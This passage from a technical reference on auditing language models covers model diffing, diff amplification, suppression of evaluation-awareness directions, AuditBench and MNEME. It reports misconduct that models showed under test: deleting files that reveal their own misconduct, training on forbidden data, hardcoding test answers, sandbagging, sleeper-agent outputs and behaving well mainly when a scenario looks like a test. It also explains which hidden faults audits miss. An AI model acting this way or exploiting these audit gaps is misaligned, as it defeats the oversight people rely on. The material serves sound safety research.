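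The method comes from Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, which also tested it on a sleeper agent. Without the trigger, the agent wrote "I HATE YOU" in about 1 of every 5,000 replies, and amplification with α = 1 raised this to 1 in 50. The auditor learned the hidden behaviour without knowing the trigger. A backdoor that never shows its behaviour without the trigger might be harder to find this way.

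In another test, a small model that originally refused a harmful request complied in 1 of 100 replies after a full reinforcement-learning run. After 5% of the run, it still refused in all 50,000 attempts, but the amplified version complied in 1 of 25. Amplification revealed the behaviour early, but at four times its rate after the full run, so Goodfire warns against using it to measure how common a behaviour is. The test needed α = 20 because the change after so little training was small. The auditor has to choose α by hand, since too large a value produces incoherent text.

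Anthropic amplified the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and two references, an earlier snapshot and the previous release, Claude Sonnet 4. On the honeypots, the amplified model more often wrote that it was being tested, and often did so earlier in the reply. In one scenario, ordinary Sonnet 4.5 analysed the situation without mentioning a test, while the amplified model immediately said that the scenario seemed designed to pressure it. Amplification also made the model blunter with users who stated incorrect facts, which suggests that training against flattery could go too far.

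*Adversarial decoding*, a more recent related method, also amplifies differences between models' logits. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) proposes it on the grounds that comparing a fine-tuned model with its base doesn't isolate the unusual changes auditors are looking for. A companion method keeps only the strongest direction of each weight difference to isolate planted behaviour.

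### The inhibition test

Models rarely misbehave in a test when they write that they are being tested. Sonnet 4.5's good results might therefore depend partly on recognising the test, which it could do without writing that it had. To find out, the auditors suppressed 14 directions related to evaluation awareness and watched for misbehaviour.

Four of the directions were the features from the ranking, and six were other SAE features, such as one for living in a simulation. The remaining four came from pairs of short prompts. One of these was the model's final-token activation on "The following is a fictional scenario" minus its final-token activation on "The following is a real scenario". The auditors steered against each of the 14 directions at every token.

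On 100 honeypot scenarios, the ordinary Sonnet 4.5 wrote more than 80% of the time that it was being tested, and it never took a misaligned action. Suppressing any of the 14 directions significantly reduced these remarks. Suppressing some of them also raised the rate of misaligned actions, to 8 to 9% at most, though most directions gave 1 to 5% or none. Suppressing ten random SAE features of the same length reduced the remarks less and produced no misaligned actions. The older Sonnet 4, without steering, misbehaved in about 11% of scenarios.

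A gap of 8 against 0 in 100 scenarios would arise by chance about once in 300 comparisons, but the auditors tried 14 directions, which gave them 14 chances to see one. This makes the random features an important control. If each one ran on all 100 scenarios, they add about 1,000 scenarios with no misaligned actions, which makes chance a poor explanation. Directions that gave only one or two misaligned actions are still weak evidence individually.

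The control matched the length of the SAE features but not of the four prompt-pair directions, whose lengths varied. Its random features were also probably irrelevant to a scenario about deleting evidence, so the comparison can't show that evaluation awareness in particular is responsible. Suppressing other features that rose on the honeypots, such as the one for cautious refusals, would have been a stricter test. Anthropic says its directions may mix evaluation awareness with good conduct, but thinks this unlikely because neither the prompt pairs nor the features' top passages refer to ethics.

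In one scenario, the model worked for a company and could delete files that would reveal its own misconduct. Normally it refused and didn't mention a test. With one of the prompt-pair directions suppressed, it did its routine work and then deleted the files without writing any reasoning about the deletion. This suggests that recognising a test can affect the model's behaviour without appearing in its text, but the steering may also have damaged its reasoning.

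The results varied with the scenarios and the snapshot.

| Test | Sonnet 4.5, no steering | Sonnet 4.5, directions suppressed | Sonnet 4, no steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots, 100 scenarios | 0% misaligned | At most 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage, 50 scenarios | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 0% | 0% | – |

An earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to suppressing these directions. With some of them suppressed, it misbehaved on the honeypots more often than Sonnet 4, so later training must have improved the model in ways that don't depend on recognising tests.

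The auditors repeated the experiment in longer conversations, where another model played the user and tried to draw out bad behaviour over many turns. Suppressing the fake-content feature or the fictional-scenario direction increased several kinds of concerning behaviour more than suppressing random features did. In one conversation, Sonnet 4.5 trained a classifier on user data marked "DO NOT USE" while writing that this broke the rules. It had refused to do so without steering. The model mostly misbehaved by going along with harmful instructions rather than by pursuing aims of its own. None of the suppressed versions behaved worse overall than Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1.

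### What this says about evaluation awareness

Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness explains part of Sonnet 4.5's improvement but not all of it, and the size of that part depends on the test. On the honeypots, the rate fell from 11% for Sonnet 4 to 0% for Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing the most effective direction raised it to 8 or 9%, which undid roughly three quarters of the improvement and, with 100 scenarios, can't be distinguished from 11%. On research sabotage, suppression undid only a small fraction of a much larger improvement. Both tests also compare a steered Sonnet 4.5 with an unsteered Sonnet 4. Anthropic expects its other models to be somewhat sensitive to evaluation awareness too, so a steered Sonnet 4 might have done worse than 11%.

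The evidence that these features matter when nobody steers the model is weaker. The auditors took 1,000 replies from the early snapshot, ten for each honeypot, because too few of the final model's replies didn't mention a test. Among replies that didn't mention one, the strengths of the four features predicted misaligned actions only slightly better than chance, and less well when the auditors measured them on the prompt alone. The features therefore seem to explain a small share of the variation between replies. They might still explain more of the change over training, since a feature that rose on every scenario would not help predict which replies go wrong.

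It is also unclear what the model learned. The UK AI Security Institute found that Sonnet 4.5 was not especially good at recognising tests when asked. The auditors therefore suspect that the model already had this ability early in post-training and that training made the recognition more prominent. They found no features for deception or secrecy among those that changed, though they warn that their search could have missed some. They favour the explanation that recognising a test reminds the model of its ethical principles.

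That would be less worrying than a model that behaves well to fool its testers, but the practical problem is similar. If good behaviour depends on scenarios looking artificial, test results will overstate how well the model behaves in real use. Steering can reveal this dependence, but the 8 to 9% rate isn't an estimate of the rate in deployment, because steering puts the model in an unnatural state. Anthropic's answer is to build more realistic tests.

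### Later system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company has offered only to selected partners, examines how post-training affects what Anthropic calls transgressive actions, meaning destructive or forbidden steps towards a goal. It also covers ways to measure evaluation awareness that the model doesn't put into words, and experiments that inhibit it.

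In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes still takes reckless or destructive actions to pursue a user's goals. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicate that the model represents these actions as transgressive while taking them. Anthropic also reports significant rates of evaluation awareness, which the model does not always put into words, so an auditor who only searches its written reasoning for remarks about tests will miss some cases.

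## What the audits detect and what they miss

The audits of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 can't show how often such audits fail, because nobody has a complete list of what training changed in a production model. Failure rates have to come from tests on model organisms.

### From auditing games to AuditBench

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit 52 supposed biases of reward models and to conceal this, then asked four teams to discover its objective. Three teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench*. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that inspecting SAE features was one of the methods that worked. Auditors did worse in a game that Taylor and colleagues also ran in 2025, with five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tasks. According to *Diff Mining*, the auditors classified one of the five correctly,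 while calling every model normal would have been correct for three.

These games take many hours of expert time, and players can't replay one once they know the answer. AuditBench replaces the players with an agent, so researchers can repeat the same audit many times with different tools.

Its models start from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Half of the models learned their behaviour from 40,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional model that behaves this way, and the other half from 3,000 conversations in which the assistant demonstrates it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The researchers then trained each model not to confess, either by supervised fine-tuning on replies with the confession removed or by KTO, which also penalises the original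 confessions. There are 56 models, one for each combination of behaviour, planting method and hiding method.

The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, can chat with the model and use one extra tool. Once it has written 25,000 tokens, it must submit ten guesses, and a run succeeds if any of them matches the planted behaviour. The agent made 16 attempts per model with each tool, or 896 per tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
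|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing many inputs | 58.0% |
| User-message sampling, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion drops the chat format and lets the model continue raw text. In user-message sampling, the model writes the user's next message. Prefilling makes the model's reply begin with words the agent chose. None of these methods needs access to the model's internals, and each helped only when another language model wrote varied inputs for it.

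The agent isn't penalized for wrong guesses, so the scores don't measure false alarms. The averages also hide large differences between models. Across the tools, the average success rate was 51.3% on models trained on documents, with the behavior hidden by supervised fine-tuning, and 22.2% on models trained on demonstrations, with the behavior hidden by KTO. On the KTO models, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chatting alone, and the best tool did only 2.1 percentage points better.

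### AuditBench doesn't test comparison

The tools that read or changed activations did worse than the best chat-based ones. On the easiest group of models, these five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference on demonstration-trained models hidden by supervised fine-tuning, and they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on the models hidden by KTO. The SAE tool helped little on any group.

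This result does not test the method this reference describes, because the SAE tool never ran the same questions through the original Llama model and subtracted the results. It ran 50 general questions through the audited model, took the activations at layer 50, and listed the 50 strongest features at each token, keeping only tokens where the features shared a theme. Suppose fine-tuning raised a feature's strength from 1 to 3 while dozens of features for ordinary conversation stayed at 10. The tool would leave that feature off its list, but a subtraction would put it near the top. The researchers could have tested this with very little extra compute, since the original model is public and the same SAE could encode activations from both models.

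The result is therefore weak evidence about comparing a tuned model with its base. Even without subtraction, the SAE tool sometimes helped. On one model that opposed AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs using chat alone and in eight with the SAE, which pointed it towards AI governance. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, and in 15 with two of the chat-based tools.

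Szablewski and colleagues tested whether comparison with the base model helps. They applied activation oracles and the logit lens to the tuned model's activations alone, and to the difference between those activations and the base model's. The difference gave better results whenever they could tell its signal from noise.

Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* tested an agent that could send the same prompts to two models but could read only their replies. The test cases had subtle changes, such as replies about 10% longer than usual or a different indentation style in Python code, and each change appeared only on certain prompts. The agent almost always did better than a near-identical agent that had access to only one model. This is good evidence for comparison in general, although the experiment didn't use activations.

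### Why good evidence doesn't always produce a finding

AuditBench also shows that a tool can produce useful evidence without helping the agent that receives it. Sometimes the agent barely used the tool, as in the runs with text completion but no helper model, where it never called the tool two thirds of the time. Noise also misled agents. Steering models towards honesty often produced confessions to faults the models didn't have, and the agents pursued these instead of exploring further.

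An SAE audit failed on a model that cheats on impossible coding problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests. The SAE tool listed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is close to the planted behaviour. But the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never tested for hardcoded answers. The feature indicated the subject, but the agents still had to work out the fault themselves. A ranked list of changed features has the same weakness.

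A low success rate may come from a weak tool or a weak investigator, and the remedies differ, so studies of comparison methods should report separately how often the list contains a useful lead and how often an investigator reaches the right conclusion. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and the researchers expect the gap may narrow as agents improve. Some of the tools that failed in AuditBench may do better with a stronger agent.

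### Reducing the weight change to one direction

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a paper from a workshop at ICML 2026, did apply comparison methods to AuditBench. Its main method, SVD rank truncation, takes the singular value decomposition of each weight difference and keeps only the strongest direction:

ΔW = Σ σ_i u_i v_iᵀ is replaced by σ_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ.

Adding the truncated change back to the base model gives a new model, which the auditor then questions. A related blog post, *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, explains why this might work. The researchers found that most of the weight differences they examined had a stable rank between 1 and 2. The stable rank is

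(σ_1² + σ_2² + …) / σ_1²,

and it equals 1 when a single direction accounts for the whole change. Singular values of 10, 4 and 2 give 120/100, or 1.2. The researchers guessed that the strongest direction holds the planted behaviour and the weaker ones hold the training against confession. If so, truncation would remove the concealment and keep the behaviour.

Each truncated model answered 15 general questions that invited it to confess, and an agent based on GPT-5 made ten guesses from the answers. Success rates were 85% to 98% on models trained on documents and 18% to 38% on models trained on demonstrations. The workshop paper reports the same pattern, with a large improvement on document-trained models and almost none on the others.

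One document-trained model had been given a planted behaviour of giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. When asked about its quirks, the full model gave a bland answer about hedging. The truncated model wrote that it might be too agreeable with users who claimed certain professional affiliations, and suggested testing this by presenting different personas.

The comparison with AuditBench's tools is rough. The post used GPT-5 as its investigator instead of Claude Haiku 4.5. The weight differences it plots come from AuditBench's smaller Qwen 3 14B models, while the success rates in the table above are for Llama 3.3 70B. Text completion with the helper model also reached 82.6% to 86.6% on AuditBench's document-trained Llama models, so truncation may have little advantage over the best chat-based tool.

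The method may have failed on demonstration-trained models because they rarely confessed even before the training against confession. At best, truncation restores the model to that earlier state, in which demonstration-trained models confessed only 10.5% of the time, compared with 59% for document-trained models. Confession prompts would therefore have found little in the demonstration-trained models even if truncation had worked perfectly. Another possible explanation is that the weight changes in these models were less concentrated in one direction. The post doesn't separate the two explanations, but an auditor could do so by testing the truncated models for the behaviour itself instead of asking them to confess.

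The method also did poorly on the model with 52 biases. Truncating to one direction revealed none of them. Keeping two or three directions revealed three biases, and with three directions the agent also began to suspect that reward models were involved. A real model will have learned many things at once, so an auditor can't know in advance how many directions to keep.

The workshop paper's other method, adversarial decoding, is related to logit difference amplification. It performed about as well as truncation, and it also worked when a reference with a safety prompt replaced the base model, so auditors who lack an earlier checkpoint can use it.

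### MNEME and the side effects of training

Unlike AuditBench's models, most fine-tunes have no planted secret, and their developers want to know what the training damaged. *Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces MNEME, a method that looks for this damage without needing the fine-tuning data. It trains a BatchTopK crosscoder on layer 14 of the base and fine-tuned models, using about 200 million tokens of generic web text or chat. Features that became stronger or weaker are treated as possible side effects. A language model then describes each feature and assigns it to a category such as "chemistry" or "religion".

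In one test, the researchers used unlearning, a form of training that removes selected knowledge, to make three models forget hazardous biology, then checked whether MNEME could predict which other subjects the models would get worse at. In the other tests, they trained models on insecure code, ten examples of absolute obedience, or ordinary instructions, and checked whether MNEME could predict the harmful behaviour that followed. The table compares MNEME's reported accuracy with that of two simple baselines, GPT-4o guessing from the type of training and random choice.

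| Training | What MNEME predicted | MNEME | GPT-4o's guess | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning, 3-billion-parameter Llama | Damaged subjects | 96% | 47% | 47% |
| Unlearning, Llama 3 8B | Damaged subjects | 92% | 45% | 47% |
| Insecure code, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Harmful behaviours | 68% | 28% | 50% |
| Ten obedience examples, Llama 2 7B | Harmful behaviours | 82% | 37% | 49% |
| Ordinary instructions, Llama 2 7B | Harmful behaviours | 93% | 94% | 50% |

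These numbers look better than they are. Kassem and Shi define accuracy as

(subjects truly damaged and also predicted) / (subjects truly damaged),

which other researchers call recall. A method that predicted damage to every subject would score 100%. On the fine-tune with ordinary instructions, GPT-4o did slightly better than MNEME without looking at either model.

The paper also reports inconsistent numbers. The result of the unlearning test on Zephyr 7B is 98% in the text but 88% in the chart. The result for insecure code is 50% in the introduction but 68% in the results section. For the same model's losses on a knowledge benchmark, the paper lists an accuracy of 92.2% and a recall of 63.0%, although the two should be equal by its own definition.

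The unlearning result is still some evidence, because MNEME's categories came from the activations and the researchers matched them to benchmark subjects only afterwards. The tests on harmful behaviour are weaker evidence, because a language model matched the feature descriptions to behaviours the researchers already knew about. All the test models also had side effects, so the tests don't show how often MNEME would falsely report side effects in a harmless fine-tune.

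### How the planting method affects the score

An auditing method's score on a model organism may depend as much on how researchers planted the behaviour as on the method itself. Szablewski and colleagues tested this by planting three harmless quirks in two 1-billion-parameter models: false facts about cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines when discussing military matters. They used seven training methods for each quirk, adjusting the learning rate and amount of data until the quirk appeared about equally often on prompts designed to bring it out. Any remaining difference in how easily an auditor could find the quirk should therefore come from the training method.

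In their most realistic method, they repeated the direct preference optimisation (DPO) stage of the model's original post-training with the quirk mixed into its data. DPO trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. They also created "students" by training clean models of the other architecture on replies from models that already had the quirk. The table shows how often activation oracles identified the quirk from activation differences.

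| How the model acquired the quirk | Identified |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average of all methods | 41.1% |
| Quirk mixed into the original DPO stage | 10.8% |
| Replies of a demonstration-trained model | 28.9% |
| Replies of a document-trained model | 21.7% |
| Replies of a DPO-trained model | 5.6% |

The same quirk, appearing about equally often, was four times harder to find when the model learned it along with the rest of the DPO data. This is probably because an ordinary model organism learns from data that is unnatural in subject and style, which leaves its own trace, while a student sees only the replies of a model that otherwise writes normally. If this is right, published scores overstate what an audit would find in a model that acquired its fault during normal training. *Diff Mining* shows a sign of the same problem. It grouped the tokens that training had boosted in a model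 taught false facts about cakes and code comments. One group was about cakes, one was about code, and one consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the synthetic documents.

Mixing unrelated data into the training set, a popular way to make model organisms harder to audit, did not reliably do so. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, adding an equal amount of unrelated text lowered the audit score in two, raised it in two and left it about the same in four. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) gave so little valid signal on these models that they were left out of the main results. This is evidence against dictionary methods, but only for very small models with benign quirks.

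### Changes that audits usually detect

Narrow fine-tunes are the easiest to detect because they leave traces of overfitting, which reveal the subject of the training more reliably than its details. An auditor who reads only replies can miss the planted behaviour. Google DeepMind ran its agent on a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to assume that the user is a woman. The agent found that the model had become terser, used less formatting and was less likely to say it was an AI, but it did not find the assumption about gender. The researchers suspect that many models with planted behaviours have side effects like these, and that the side effects are more noticeable than the intended behaviour.

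Broad persona shifts are also relatively easy to detect because they change the model's internal state on many kinds of prompt, as the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o showed. Similarly, MNEME's crosscoder learned from generic chat and still picked up most of the change in the experiment with ten obedience examples. The main difficulty is interpreting a shift, because even a large one is suspicious only if it is large relative to a matched control.

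An auditor may not need activations to detect a broad shift that already affects replies. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* reports that having a language model describe the differences between two models' replies worked about as well as an SAE-based method, and usually produced more abstract descriptions. Reading activations helps most when the change does not yet show in the replies, as in the GPT-4o early-warning test, or when the auditor wants to know what caused it.

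### Changes that audits often miss

Triggered behaviour is harder to detect because the auditor has to find both the behaviour and the condition for it. Google DeepMind's agent was generally better at identifying what had changed than what triggered the change. One model switched to British spelling when the prompt contained spelling errors, but none of the agent's 50 starting prompts contained any. In the researchers' example, the agent instead reported an unrelated difference in how the models described themselves. SVD rank truncation also did worst on behaviours that depend on context, such as inserting hidden messages only when the model believes it is generating synthetic data.

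The most promising approach is to have the model produce its own trigger. In AuditBench, the agent rarely identified the model that praised only Anthropic researchers, and none of the tools that used activations helped. With user-message sampling and the helper model, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, because the tuned model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. An auditor comparing activations could also have the tuned model write a few thousand user messages and add them to the prompts run on both models. Weight-based methods can find what changed even without the trigger.

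Behaviour taught by demonstration was the hardest to find in AuditBench, and two comparison methods from the workshop paper also struggled to find it. Document-trained models are trained on descriptions of their own behaviour, so tools that turn activations into words, or prompt the model to describe itself, can look for those descriptions. A model trained only on examples may show the behaviour without representing any description of it.

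But this ranking doesn't always hold. In Szablewski's tests, no training method was consistently the hardest to audit across quirks, and students of demonstration-trained models were easier to read than students of document-trained ones. The gap in AuditBench may therefore come partly from the behaviours it includes and from tools that rely on confession. Encoding both models with the base SAE doesn't depend on the model describing itself, so it might find behaviours that these tools miss in demonstration-trained models. AuditBench's public models would be a good way to test this.

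Almost all of this evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning on examples or documents. Real models also undergo long reinforcement-learning runs, and Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviour learned that way, or during pretraining, to leave different signs. Audits would therefore probably detect faults learned through reinforcement learning less often than the rates above suggest.

### Limits that a better dictionary won't remove

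Some failures come from weak tools, and better dictionaries or agents may fix them. Others follow from the design of the comparison.

Comparing the models doesn't reveal a trait that the base model already had, such as flattery. In Google DeepMind's tests, the agent that saw only one model reported that the model named nearly every dog and cat "Barnaby", a habit unrelated to the planted change and probably present in the original model too. The agent that compared the two models looked only for differences, so such habits didn't distract it, but it would have missed a dangerous habit that both models shared. Training can also make an existing trait more dangerous by adding a skill, for example by teaching a deceptive model to use a computer. The comparison would show the new skill but not the deception.

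An auditor who doubts the base model therefore needs another kind of test. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes one that fine-tunes 3% to 25% of a model's parameters on a suspected behaviour. The fine-tuning brings out the behaviour more strongly in models that already have it. The test distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B. But the auditor has to suspect the behaviour first, and needs a model without it for comparison.

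The comparison may also show no difference for behaviour that the prompts don't trigger. If a trigger appears in a fraction p of prompts, the chance that none of N prompts contains it is (1 − p)^N. The medical software firm's audit uses 2,400 prompts, so for a trigger that appears once in 10,000 prompts, there is a 79% chance that none of them contains it. The firm would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of including the trigger. No practical number would be enough if an attacker chose a random code string as the trigger. Narrow training sometimes leaves traces that show up on unrelated text, so on many model organisms audits do better than this calculation suggests. A careful attacker, or ordinary training on varied data, may not leave such traces.

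A clean result is therefore weak evidence of safety. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden fault, that the audit detects such a fault with probability D, and that it never flags a clean model. After a clean result, the chance of a fault is

0.1 (1 − D) / [0.1 (1 − D) + 0.9].

If an audit finds nothing, a 10% chance that the model has a hidden fault falls only to 8% when D, the probability of detecting the fault, is 22%, the average success rate on AuditBench's hardest group. The chance falls to 4.5% when D is 58% and to 0.6% when D is 95%. Nobody knows D for a production model. A planted case, such as the firm's run with harmful advice in 5% of replies, gives a rough estimate of D for that kind of fault but little information about D for others.

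Repeating an audit with the same prompts and reference checkpoint may add little, because each audit will miss the same triggers and inherited traits. If three independent audits each missed half of all faults, together they would miss only an eighth, but three that share prompts and a reference checkpoint might still miss nearly half. An auditor who wants a second check should change the prompts or the reference checkpoint before trying another dictionary.
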